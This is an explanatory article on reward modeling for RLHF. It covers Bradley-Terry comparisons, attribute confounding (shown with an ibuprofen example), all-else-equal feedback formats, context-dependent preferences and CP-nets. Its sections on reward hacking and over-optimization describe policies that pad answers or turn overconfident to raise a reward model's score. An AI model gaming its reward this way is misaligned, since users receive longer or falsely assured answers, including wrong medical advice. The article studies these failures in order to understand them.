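# All-else-equal feedback and whole-response comparisons in reward modeling

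## How reward models learn from whole-response comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. For example, a simple program can check a sum or run code, but it can't check whether advice about a sore knee is correct, sensible and kind. People judge a sample of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their judgments and can give any response a numerical score. The language model in training, called the *policy*, then learns to produce responses that score highly.

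Reward models usually learn from *holistic comparisons*, in which a person reads two whole responses and picks the one that is better overall. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two reasons for this approach. People can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, and nobody knows how to put human values directly into a function that a computer could optimize. Some researchers instead ask people to judge one *attribute* of a response, such as its accuracy, length or tone, with everything else held equal. How much this could help depends on what whole-response comparisons miss.

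### From a click to a policy

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons of whole responses. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and asked it for help with whatever they liked. At each turn they saw two possible responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. Workers could also mark how strong their preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated all the others as plain wins and losses. The dataset therefore recorded which response won, but not whether the worker was reacting to a wrong fact, a cold tone or a tidy bulleted list.

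The next step is to train the reward model, a language model with an added output that produces one number, until the winners tend to score above the losers. Then the policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most recipes also penalize the policy for drifting from its starting point. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities become more different.

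Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that both methods rely on the same statistical assumption. DPO therefore also has the problem described below.

### The Bradley-Terry model

That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the reward of response A. The chance that a person prefers A to B is then

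P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward, σ(r(A) − r(B)) for short. When two responses have the same reward, people split evenly. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. To fit the reward model, one minimizes the sum, over all the comparisons in the data, of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

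A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response two points below.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one way to interpret the element of chance in a person's choice. On this reading, every response has one fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution. So 88% means that 88 in 100 annotators, drawn at random, would pick A. Some patterns of preference don't fit any set of scores. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic case of three equal groups of people whose rankings of three responses form a loop, so that two thirds prefer the first to the second, two thirds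 the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first.

The formula also depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt changes nothing. Sun and colleagues note that each response typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for each response. The reward model therefore has to rely on features that responses share. In the simplest case, where reward is a weighted sum of attributes, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences in those attributes, so it matters a great deal which attributes differ together.

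### When accurate answers are always longer

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets. A good answer says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of those medicines, and that a pharmacist should check the combination first, while a bad answer says it's fine. Answers also differ in length, and in tone, from brusque to warm. These attributes don't vary independently, because adding caveats makes an answer longer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) uses nearly the same example, in which complete answers usually need elaboration, so few are also succinct.

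Suppose each answer is scored 1 or 0 for accuracy and for length, leaving tone aside for now. People give accuracy a weight of 2 and don't care about length, so the true weights are (2, 0). Suppose every pair in the data has one accurate, long answer and one inaccurate, short answer. The accurate answer leads by two points, and 88% of annotators choose it.

These choices determine only the sum of the two weights, so the individual weights can't be recovered from them. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give a lead of 2, so they all predict 88% and have the same average loss, about 0.37 per comparison. The same is true of any other pair that adds up to 2. A million more comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

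Training does end up somewhere, of course. If it starts from (0, 0) and follows the slope of the loss, it changes both weights by the same amount at every step, because the two attributes always differ together. It stops at (1, 1). Here is what the candidate weights predict for that pair and for two others which the data never contained:

| Weights (accuracy, length) | Accurate and long preferred to inaccurate and short | Long preferred to short, equal accuracy | Accurate and short preferred to inaccurate and long |
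|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the truth | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 88% | 12% |

A policy that trains on (1, 1) gains a point by padding its answer with restatements and general advice about healthy living that don't help the user. Worse, a long wrong answer about ibuprofen now scores the same as a short right one. The penalty for drift offers limited protection. Under the standard objective, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β at 0.1, one spurious point multiplies the padded answer's probability relative to the plain one by about 22,000.

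Comparing two equally accurate answers, one long and one short, would help distinguish the three candidates. Accuracy cancels out, so they predict that people will prefer the longer answer 50%, 73% and 88% of the time. One person's choice is partly chance, so it isn't enough to identify the right candidate, but a hundred people's choices would easily separate 50% from 73%. If they split evenly, the weight on length is 0, and since the weights add up to 2, the weight on accuracy must be 2.

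*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account, for a simple class of policies, of how an irrelevant feature gets learned. The feature either predicts the winner directly or varies along with a feature that matters. Both depend on the distribution that the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from it doesn't fix this. Adding "ties", pairs equal in quality that differ only in the irrelevant feature, does help. The researchers pick the winner of each tie by a coin toss, which assumes they already know that the feature is worthless. Asking people to pick the winner avoids that assumption, since they may turn out to value the feature, for example by preferring short answers.

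### How far real data resemble the example

Real attributes are seldom perfectly correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of partial correlation using UltraFeedback, a public dataset with scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They built labels from a known rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. They varied how strongly the two attributes correlated in training, then tested on pairs where the correlation ran the other way. Accuracy on those pairs fell from 64.5% with no correlation in training to 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9. On test pairs that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, well within the range where accuracy on the reversed pairs suffers. Unlike in the ibuprofen case,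 unlimited data would solve this problem, because some pairs do break the pattern but are too rare in the existing data.

Noise has a similar effect. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), preference depended only on content, but the reward model had a noisy measure of content and an exact measure of length. The model gave length a weight of about 0.53, because length helped to predict the part of content that the noisy measure missed. Annotators judging a medical answer are in a similar position, since they can all see its length but few can check the pharmacology. Bai and colleagues didn't expect their workers to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. The resulting reward model did well on most of a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Its few confident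 mistakes were alike. In one, it strongly favored a polished but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections over a plain admission of ignorance.

The way developers build pairs can also introduce confounders. If one model writes all the winning responses and another writes all the losing ones, any habit of the first model predicts which response wins. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares such data with data from a varied pool of models, and the training curves suggest that the policy learned signals other than the intended preference.

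### Reward hacking and over-optimization

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stagnates or falls. The padded ibuprofen answer is a small example. Reward hacking in practice usually involves length, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), but a length bias can also favor short answers. In mathematical reasoning, the standard reward models in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gave longer responses lower scores.

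*Over-optimization* is the stage of training at which raising the measured reward further lowers the true reward. Measuring it requires a true reward for comparison, and collecting enough human judgments to provide one is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell. When they sampled many answers and kept the one that a small model scored highest, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). This curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β).

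Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline. If the small model's score were the gold score plus noise of that kind, selecting on it would bring diminishing returns but never a loss. Either the noise was of a more harmful kind or the small models had systematic faults. Misplaced weight on length would be one such fault.

More comparisons reduce the errors that come from having too little data, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Taken at face value, this means that doubling the maximum gain possible with 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion. Their theory also assumes that quality varies independently from one response to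 the next and that no second attribute varies with it.

An obvious fix is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this on a small Llama model in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The answers got shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty had neither side effect, so the penalty caused them. Once length was penalized, the policy shifted to another feature that the reward model overvalued. In the ibuprofen example, a self-assured tone could raise the score once length no longer does.

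### What whole-response comparisons do well

The great advantage of comparing whole responses is that nobody has to list the relevant attributes in advance. For example, an answer about ibuprofen might be accurate, short and warm, but also suggest skipping blood pressure tablets for a few days. An annotator who notices the suggestion will reject the answer, even if no designer thought to include "does not volunteer dangerous advice" as an attribute. Bai and colleagues argue that human feedback has its biggest edge where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize. Lambert says in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one number. That makes the model hard to inspect, but it also means that it reflects all of these qualities.

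Whole-response comparisons also show how people trade one attribute against another. If 73% of people prefer an accurate, brusque answer to an inaccurate, warm one, accuracy outweighs warmth by one point of reward. Asking about each attribute separately would show that people like both, but not how much of one they would give up for the other.

### The all-else-equal judgment

The pair that fixed the calculation also compared two responses, but the question was much narrower. It was whether the longer of two equally accurate answers is better. An *all-else-equal* (or *ceteris paribus*) judgment is a preference between two values of one attribute with every other attribute held fixed. It may carry a condition, such as preferring a brisk tone *if the user is in a hurry*, and there are several ways to ask people for one.

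The pair that varied only in length fixed the problem because somebody had already suspected length. It would not have helped if the problem had been a self-assured tone. A reward made from separate judgments depends on choosing the right attributes, measuring each one in a response, and weighting them correctly, and a policy can exploit a mistake in any of these steps as readily as it exploits a bonus for padding. This leaves open whether splitting feedback into parts reduces reward hacking or moves the error from the annotator's overall preference to the selection, scoring and weighting of the parts.

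## Ways to ask an all-else-equal question

Suppose the designer of a medical assistant wants to know how much length should count in answers to the ibuprofen question. They could ask people for a general rule, or show them two answers that differ only in length. They could also show people two ordinary answers and ask them to consider only length, or have them rate the wordiness of one answer at a time. All four methods produce data about length, but not all of them show whether people want a longer answer.

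### Stating a general rule

People can state a preference without seeing any responses, for example "if the answer is accurate, I prefer it longer". *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 1999) describes how to collect such statements for decisions like choosing a product. For each attribute, the person says which other attributes affect their preference about it, then ranks its values for each combination of those other attributes' values. If someone's preference about length depends only on accuracy, they rank lengths twice, once for accurate answers and once for inaccurate ones. They might prefer inaccurate answers to be short, since a short answer has less room for mistakes.

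The statement about accurate answers applies to every pair of accurate answers that differ only in length, so it covers two warm answers as well as two brusque ones. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 possible kinds of answer and 523,776 pairs, far too many to ask about. A single statement about length with one condition settles 256 of those pairs. CP-nets, a formal theory of such statements, can be used to work out what several of them imply together.

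The drawback is that nobody checks the statement against a real answer, so people have to know their preferences in the abstract and remember every condition that matters. Someone who pictures a useful explanation of drug interactions may say they like long answers, then give up halfway through a real one. If they like length only in warm answers but forgot to mention tone, their rule is wrong for every pair of brusque answers. The statements also don't specify how to trade one attribute off against another, as Boutilier and colleagues point out.

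### Choosing within a controlled pair

In a controlled pair, the designer makes two responses that differ in only one attribute. For example, they take an accurate, warm answer about ibuprofen, make a longer version with the same facts and tone, and ask an annotator which is better. The annotator chooses between the responses as usual and doesn't need to know that the question is about length. The data consist of the winner and the attribute that differed.

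Such a pair is hard to make. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told a language model to reverse the sentiment of responses and change nothing else. The rewrites also changed things like typos, tone, length and grammar. To detect this, they had the model rewrite each response again, back to its original sentiment. A reward model's scores for the double rewrites were distributed differently from its scores for the originals, which would not have happened if only sentiment had changed. An annotator who prefers the rewritten answer might therefore be reacting to its cleaner spelling.

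Length is also hard to isolate, because any words added to an answer must say something. Repeating the warning about blood pressure and explaining how ibuprofen raises it both make the answer longer, but people may welcome only the explanation. A designer who tests only one kind of addition may mistake its effect for the effect of length. A single pair also tests length with only one combination of the other features. People who prefer the longer of two warm answers may still prefer the shorter of two brusque ones.

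### Comparing ordinary responses on one attribute

The designer can avoid this editing by using existing responses and asking the annotator to compare them on one attribute. For example, the annotator might see an accurate, brusque answer next to an inaccurate, warm one, with instructions to judge only which has the better tone. The designer then records the choice as a preference about tone. Whether all else is equal in this comparison depends on the annotator's ability to disregard that one answer is wrong.

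Suppose, as in the earlier example, that accuracy is worth two points and warmth one. If people judge tone alone, 73% will pick the warm answer. If they also give accuracy a quarter of its usual weight, the warm answer's lead falls to half a point and 62% will pick it. If they give accuracy its full weight, only 27% will pick the warm answer, and the question is again a holistic comparison.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people do struggle to separate attributes. The researchers had crowdworkers mark whether model outputs contained various errors, including factual ones, which the instructions said to judge in absolute terms. As a check, they included some outputs that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers marked these outputs as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though a correct product description is still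 correct when it answers the wrong question.

In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models sound more or less assertive, then compared the workers' marks with their own careful ones. Workers often missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. So a confident statement that ibuprofen is fine with blood pressure tablets could score well even when workers are asked only about accuracy. The workers saw two outputs at a time but marked each one separately, so switching from comparisons to separate marks doesn't remove this bias. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, recommend collecting ratings as well as comparisons, partly because comparisons tend to favor assertive responses. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that adding ratings would help less with factual errors than one might hope.

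The same experiment also shows how construction can fail. Telling the model to sound cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so it changed much more than tone. The researchers could see this in the outputs and set the refusals aside. It is harder to spot when annotators fail to follow an instruction, because the text doesn't show how they judged it. Finding those failures requires planted examples or a second set of expert judgments.

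### Scoring one response at a time

Annotators can also judge a single response. They might rate its wordiness, mark an error in it, or check an item on a rubric, such as whether it tells the user to ask a pharmacist.

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, the same five attributes as the earlier dataset *HelpSteer* (2023). Under their guidelines, a verbosity of 0 means an answer is as concise as it can be, and 4 means it is particularly long or wordy for what the prompt requested. These ratings don't indicate which length is better. An incorrect answer can still count as succinct, so the wrong answer that ibuprofen is fine might get a 0 for verbosity, and the accurate answer with all its caveats a 3.

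### Measurements and preferences

Answering "Which answer is longer?" means measuring an attribute, while answering "Is the longer answer better here, all else equal?" means stating a preference. Two people can agree on the measurement and disagree about the preference. This distinction is easy to miss with an attribute like correctness, since almost everyone wants more of it, but more length, complexity or formality isn't obviously better or worse.

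Most attribute-level training data contain measurements, so the designer has to decide whether more of an attribute is better and how much it should count. When Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on a benchmark, they combined the five predicted ratings using weights found by a search. For the smaller model, correctness had a weight of 0.8 and verbosity a weight of −0.4. Raising an answer's verbosity rating from 0 to 4 would therefore lower its combined score by 1.6, as much as lowering its correctness rating by two points. No annotator judged these changes equally bad. The benchmark consists of whole responses labeled as chosen or rejected, so if the search aimed for accuracy on it, holistic comparisons determined the weights.

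Even when the designer knows exactly how the attributes should count, measuring them can give a different verdict from asking people to judge directly. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented rules for office clothing, school meals, apartment pets and online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of people said only which features each item had, and the researchers then applied the rule. Another group read the rule and judged whether each item broke it.

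The first method found more violations than the second in all four settings, though logically the two should agree. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. Telling the first group about the setting, for instance that the meals should be healthy and wholesome, didn't remove the difference. People seem to be less willing to call a meal sugary when that would count against it.

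The experiment can't show which group was right, and the gap was one of the smaller ones in the only task that used text. Still, it suggests that asking whether an answer is brusque and then deducting points if it is could penalize answers whose tone people would accept if asked directly.

### Preferences that depend on the user

The conditions can concern the person asking as well as the response. A patient and a pharmacist might type the same question about ibuprofen, but the patient may want the long answer and the pharmacist the short one. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use the economist Amartya Sen's term "basic" for a value judgment meant to apply in all conceivable circumstances. They argue that many preference questions, perhaps most, ask for judgments that aren't basic, so annotators have to guess the circumstances.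 They propose choosing a context first, then judging the responses within it.

Either step can go wrong. Let D(z) be the long answer's true lead over the short one in context z, and p(z) the probability of that context given the prompt. Write D′(z) and p′(z) for a model's estimates of them. The true overall lead is the average of D(z) weighted by p(z), and Pitis and colleagues show that the model's error is at most

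Σ p(z) · |D(z) − D′(z)| + Σ |D′(z)| · |p(z) − p′(z)|

The first sum comes from errors in scoring responses within a context, and the second from errors in estimating how likely each context is. Suppose 70% of the people who ask about ibuprofen are patients, who favor the long answer by two points, and 30% are pharmacists, who favor the short one by two. The long answer's true average lead is 0.8 points. A model predicts the pharmacists' preference correctly, but it puts the patients' preference at 1.5 points and weights the two groups equally. It computes an average lead of −0.25 and wrongly ranks the short answer higher. Of the total error of 1.05 points, 0.35 comes from the error in the patients' preference and 0.7 from the error in the share of each group.

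The formula also shows how error can move from one step to the other. Without any context, all the error lies in judging the responses. If the context is as specific as "the preferred response is the long one", judging becomes trivial, but choosing the context is as hard as the original problem. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off between these extremes is smooth. They hope that a context which settles many preferences at once will be easier to supply than the preferences themselves, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

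To test the judging step, the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to build the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets. Each item has a prompt, two good responses, and two contexts that favor different responses. In one item, the user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context favors an essay with nutritional and historical facts, and the other favors one about the food industry. The datasets have 10,167 items for training and 1,000 for testing. A model that ignores the context scores about 50%, because the preferred response switches between the two contexts. The researchers judged a sample themselves and agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

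The contexts come in two versions. A *criterion* says what to look for, so the judge only has to decide which response has more of it. A *scenario* describes the user's situation, such as preparing for a business competition, and the judge must infer what that user would prefer. Every model did worse on scenarios. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90% on criteria and 75% on scenarios, and a much smaller reward model based on Mistral scored 87% and 75%. Further training, mostly on RPR data, raised the smaller model's scores to 98.5% and 96%. Some of that improvement probably reflects familiarity with this kind of test, since its score on another group's dataset rose only from 68% to 79%.

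Models sometimes ignored the context. When the researchers asked for bad answers and said to rate them higher, a small Llama 3 model still agreed with the ordinary preferences in one dataset 86.5% of the time. The retrained model did so only 29% of the time. But on users' votes from Chatbot Arena, the retrained model agreed 52% of the time, when it should have disagreed with most of them.

The Chatbot Arena votes also provide a test of the first step, choosing the context. Without any context, the retrained model agreed with 77% of the votes. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, agreement rose only to 78%. When GPT-4 could also see which response had won, agreement rose to 91%, but that figure is too optimistic because those contexts may reveal the winner. The small gain when GPT-4 couldn't see the winner suggests that much of the difficulty had moved to choosing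 the context.

A user's past choices may help a reward model predict that user's judgments. The researchers invented five users and had GPT-4 judge the RPR test items as each of them. The retrained model matched 53% of these judgments without information about the user, and 76% with a profile inferred from 32 earlier choices. Real users may be less consistent than invented ones.

In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the number of contexts people have to write. They learned several reward functions from plain wins and losses, then used 50 examples per attribute, with stated contexts, to learn when each function should apply. The method scored 82% on the RPR test items, against 66% for a single reward function. A fixed mixture of reward functions scored 78% without using the contexts. After training on a much larger general dataset, the single function scored 80% and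 the full method 81%. The stated contexts therefore seem to have added only a few points.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained a reward model to follow any principle written in everyday language, such as a preference for plain wording without jargon. The model ranked 82% of pairs correctly under principles it hadn't seen in training, compared with 63% to 71% for three ordinary reward models. Four language models produced the rankings that counted as correct, and people only checked them, so the test partly measures agreement with other models.

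The tendency to disregard context has also persisted. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tested reward models that receive examples of a user's past choices. Swapping the winners and losers in those examples changed few of the models' predictions.

A designer can add a context to any of the four kinds of question, which differ in their output and assumptions:

| Format | Example | Output | Main assumption |
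|---|---|---|---|
| General statement | "If the answer is accurate, I prefer it longer." | A preference that covers many pairs | People know their preferences in the abstract and name every condition |
| Controlled pair | "Which is better?" (only length differs) | A preference against one background | The editing changed nothing else that matters |
| Comparison on one attribute | "Considering only length, which is better?" | A preference, or a measurement if the question is "Which is longer?" | Annotators can ignore everything else |
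| Rating, error mark or rubric check | "How wordy is this answer, from 0 to 4?" | Usually a measurement | Annotators can ignore everything else, and the designer chooses the right direction and weight |

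## CP-nets: a formal theory of conditional all-else-equal preferences

Suppose a patient tells the designer of the medical assistant that, all else equal, an accurate answer is better than an inaccurate one, a long answer is better than a short one if both are accurate, and a short answer is better than a long one if both are inaccurate. None of these statements directly compares a short accurate answer with a long inaccurate one, but together they imply that the patient prefers the short accurate one. A *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, organizes such statements so that a person or a program can work out what follows from them.

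### Origins in philosophy

Philosophers studied all-else-equal preferences long before computer scientists did. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) traces the work to Sören Halldén in 1957, and then to Georg Henrik von Wright and others. Its main illustration comes from Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife, while they were choosing a living room table, that a round one is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table is better than any square one. Hansson thought most preferences people express or act on are of this kind.

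In 1991 the computer scientist Jon Doyle and colleagues, including Michael Wellman, published a logic of "relative desire" for reasoning about such statements. It resembles von Wright's logic but supports more complicated inferences. Boutilier and colleagues added a way to use the fact that a preference about one attribute often depends on only a few others.

### The definition

Hansson's remark works as a general rule only if the wood and the price never change his mind about the shape. The formal name for this is *preferential independence*. Divide the attributes into a group X and the rest, Y. X is preferentially independent of Y if, for any values x₁ and x₂ of X and any values y₁ and y₂ of Y,

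x₁y₁ ⪰ x₂y₁ exactly when x₁y₂ ⪰ x₂y₂

where ⪰ means "is at least as good as". Changing the background from y₁ to y₂ never changes the verdict on X.

The patient's preference about length fails this test because it reverses when accuracy changes. But once we know whether the answer is accurate, its tone doesn't affect which length the patient prefers. Length is then *conditionally* preferentially independent of tone, given accuracy. The formula is the same, except that a third group of attributes, Z, has the same value z in all four outcomes.

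A CP-net is a directed graph with one node for each attribute. Arrows run into an attribute from its *parents*, the attributes that its preferences depend on. Given the values of its parents, an attribute must be conditionally independent of everything else. Each node also has a table, with one row for every combination of the parents' values, and each row ranks the attribute's own values, all else equal. The patient's net has one arrow, from accuracy to length, and three rows:

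| Attribute | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | None | Accurate over inaccurate |
| Length | The answer is accurate | Long over short |
| Length | The answer is inaccurate | Short over long |

An attribute with k two-valued parents needs 2^k rows, so the tables stay small only if each attribute has few parents. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) gives a formula for the maximum total number of rows. Ten two-valued attributes with at most two parents each need no more than 35 rows. Without a limit on parents, they can need 1,023, almost as many as the 1,024 kinds of answer that could be ranked directly.

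### Working out the order

A ranking of the outcomes *satisfies* a CP-net if it agrees with every row of every table, whatever the values of the other attributes. The net *entails* a preference if every ranking that satisfies the net includes it.

With two attributes there are four kinds of answer and six pairs. Four of the pairs differ in a single attribute, so the tables settle them directly:

- Accurate and long beats inaccurate and long.
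- Accurate and short beats inaccurate and short.
- Accurate and long beats accurate and short.
- Inaccurate and short beats inaccurate and long.

If we draw a dot for each kind of answer and an arrow from the worse to the better in each of these pairs, we get the *induced preference graph*. The other two pairs differ in both attributes, and chains of arrows settle them. Accurate and short beats inaccurate and short, which beats inaccurate and long, so accurate and short beats inaccurate and long. The remaining pair works the same way, and only one order is possible (≻ means "is preferred to"):

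accurate, long ≻ accurate, short ≻ inaccurate, short ≻ inaccurate, long

In their 1999 paper, Boutilier and colleagues work through an example of the same form and call the result somewhat surprising. The accurate, short answer violates only the preference about length. The inaccurate, short answer violates only the preference about accuracy, since short is the preferred length for an inaccurate answer. The accurate, short answer ranks higher, so violating the accuracy preference is worse, even though the patient never said that accuracy matters more than length. In a CP-net, parents take priority over their children in this way.

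Accuracy takes priority over length because the first patient's preference about length depends on accuracy. Length is no advantage to this patient in an inaccurate answer, so there is nothing to trade off. For a second patient who always prefers long answers, a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one each violate one preference, so the net can't rank them. The three candidate weightings in the earlier calculation disagreed widely on this pair.

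The priority also concerns only the order of the answers. A reward that scores the accurate, short answer 0.01 points above the inaccurate, short one fits the net as well as a reward that scores it 10 points above.

With a third attribute, the priority has limits. Suppose the patient also prefers long answers with headings and short answers without them. Length is now the parent of headings, and the net's tables have five rows in total. The eight kinds of answer form 28 pairs, of which the tables settle 12 directly and chains settle another 15. The remaining pair is an accurate, short answer with headings and an inaccurate, short answer without them. The accurate answer violates the preferences about length and headings, while the inaccurate one violates only the preference about accuracy. The theory doesn't specify whether two violations lower in the graph outweigh one at the top. Most people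 would choose easily between these answers, but they would be relying on something they haven't told the designer. TCP-nets, an extension by Shimony and colleagues, also allow statements about which attributes are more important.

Attributes with no arrows between them leave far more pairs unranked. If someone has ten unconditional preferences, the net entails that one answer is better than another only if it's at least as good on all ten attributes and better on one. This is true of 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs, or about 11%. Every other pair involves a trade-off, and ranking the two answers requires weights or other information.

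### Why an acyclic net can't contradict itself

A net is *acyclic* if no path along the arrows leads back to where it started. Boutilier and colleagues prove, by induction on the number of attributes, that every acyclic net has at least one ranking that satisfies it. If there is only one attribute, its table is already the ranking.

With more attributes, at least one has no parents. In the patient's net, this is accuracy. We sort the answers into two blocks, with every accurate answer above every inaccurate one. Accuracy doesn't vary within a block, so we can delete it and keep only the rows of the other tables that apply to that block. This leaves a smaller acyclic net, which some ranking satisfies by the induction hypothesis. We order the block by that ranking.

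The combined ranking satisfies every row. It satisfies the accuracy row because it places every accurate answer above every inaccurate one. Every other row compares two answers with the same accuracy, so both are in the same block, and the order within each block already satisfies these rows.

This construction ranks the accurate answer first in the pair that the headings example left unranked, but a ranking with the inaccurate answer first also satisfies the same net. The proof shows that the statements are compatible, but not which compatible ranking the patient holds.

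### Finding the best answer

A procedure called the *forward sweep* finds the best outcome in one step per attribute. It first gives each attribute without parents its preferred value. It then moves down the arrows, setting each remaining attribute to the value ranked first in its table, given its parents' values. For the patient, the result is an accurate, long answer with headings, with the attributes set in that order.

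The sweep also works when some values can't change. If the assistant will get the pharmacology wrong whatever it does, the best remaining answer is short and has no headings. The sweep always succeeds because one can start from any answer with the fixed values and set its other attributes, one at a time in the same order, to their best values without any change making the answer worse. The result is the same for every starting answer, so it must be better than all the alternatives.

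Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with a system for displaying medical records. Under a physician's CP-net, the system hides a CT scan by default and shows an X-ray with its regions marked. When a viewer zooms in on part of the scan, the sweep switches to the plain X-ray and adds a summary of the physician's notes.

A display system can produce whichever arrangement the sweep selects, but a reward model has to score the answers a policy generates. Most of those won't be the best possible answer, so the model must be able to compare any two outcomes.

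### Comparing two answers

One outcome *dominates* another if a sequence of single-attribute changes leads from the second to the first, and each change is an improvement according to the tables. Boutilier and colleagues prove that in an acyclic net, such a sequence exists exactly when the net entails that the first outcome is preferred to the second.

The order of the changes matters. We can get from an inaccurate, long answer to an accurate, short one by shortening it first and then correcting it. If we correct it first, we get an accurate, long answer. This is the best of the four, so no further improvement is possible and we can't reach the accurate, short one.

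In a tree, where each attribute has at most one parent, a search can avoid these dead ends by following a simple rule. It changes an attribute only when no attribute below it can be improved, and it sets aside any attribute at the bottom that already has its target value. In the example, the search changes length before accuracy. In more complicated graphs, a search may have to backtrack.

Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, settled the difficulty of the general case, in which cycles are allowed. Together with the earlier results, this gives the following picture for two-valued attributes:

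| Shape of the net | Difficulty of testing dominance |
|---|---|
| Tree | At most quadratic in the number of attributes |
| No loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows, and a limited number of parents | Polynomial |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| Any acyclic net | At least as hard as NP-complete problems; Boutilier and colleagues left the exact difficulty open |
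| Any net, including cyclic ones | PSPACE-complete |

No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most researchers believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder still. For tree-shaped nets, Alanazi and colleagues cite a later method that gives a yes-or-no answer in linear time, though it can't write out the chain in that time because some chains have quadratic length. In acyclic nets with no limit on parents, even the shortest chain can be exponentially long.

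These results matter less when there are few attributes. Ten two-valued attributes produce a preference graph with 1,024 dots and 5,120 arrows, which a computer can search almost instantly. The difficulty becomes serious with dozens or hundreds of attributes.

It is easier to check whether a net permits ranking A above B than whether it entails that A is better, whatever the net's size. In an acyclic net, a single pass through the attributes is always enough to find at least one permissible order for a pair. Boutilier and colleagues show that these answers are enough to sort a set of outcomes without contradicting the net. But the sorted list also orders pairs that the net leaves open, so a designer who trained a reward model on every pair in the list would be adding preferences that nobody expressed.

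### Cycles

Two attributes can each be the other's parent, which gives the net a cycle. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and who also prefers meat with red wine and fish with white. These preferences are still consistent. Both matched dinners are better than both mismatched ones, but the matched dinners aren't ranked against each other.

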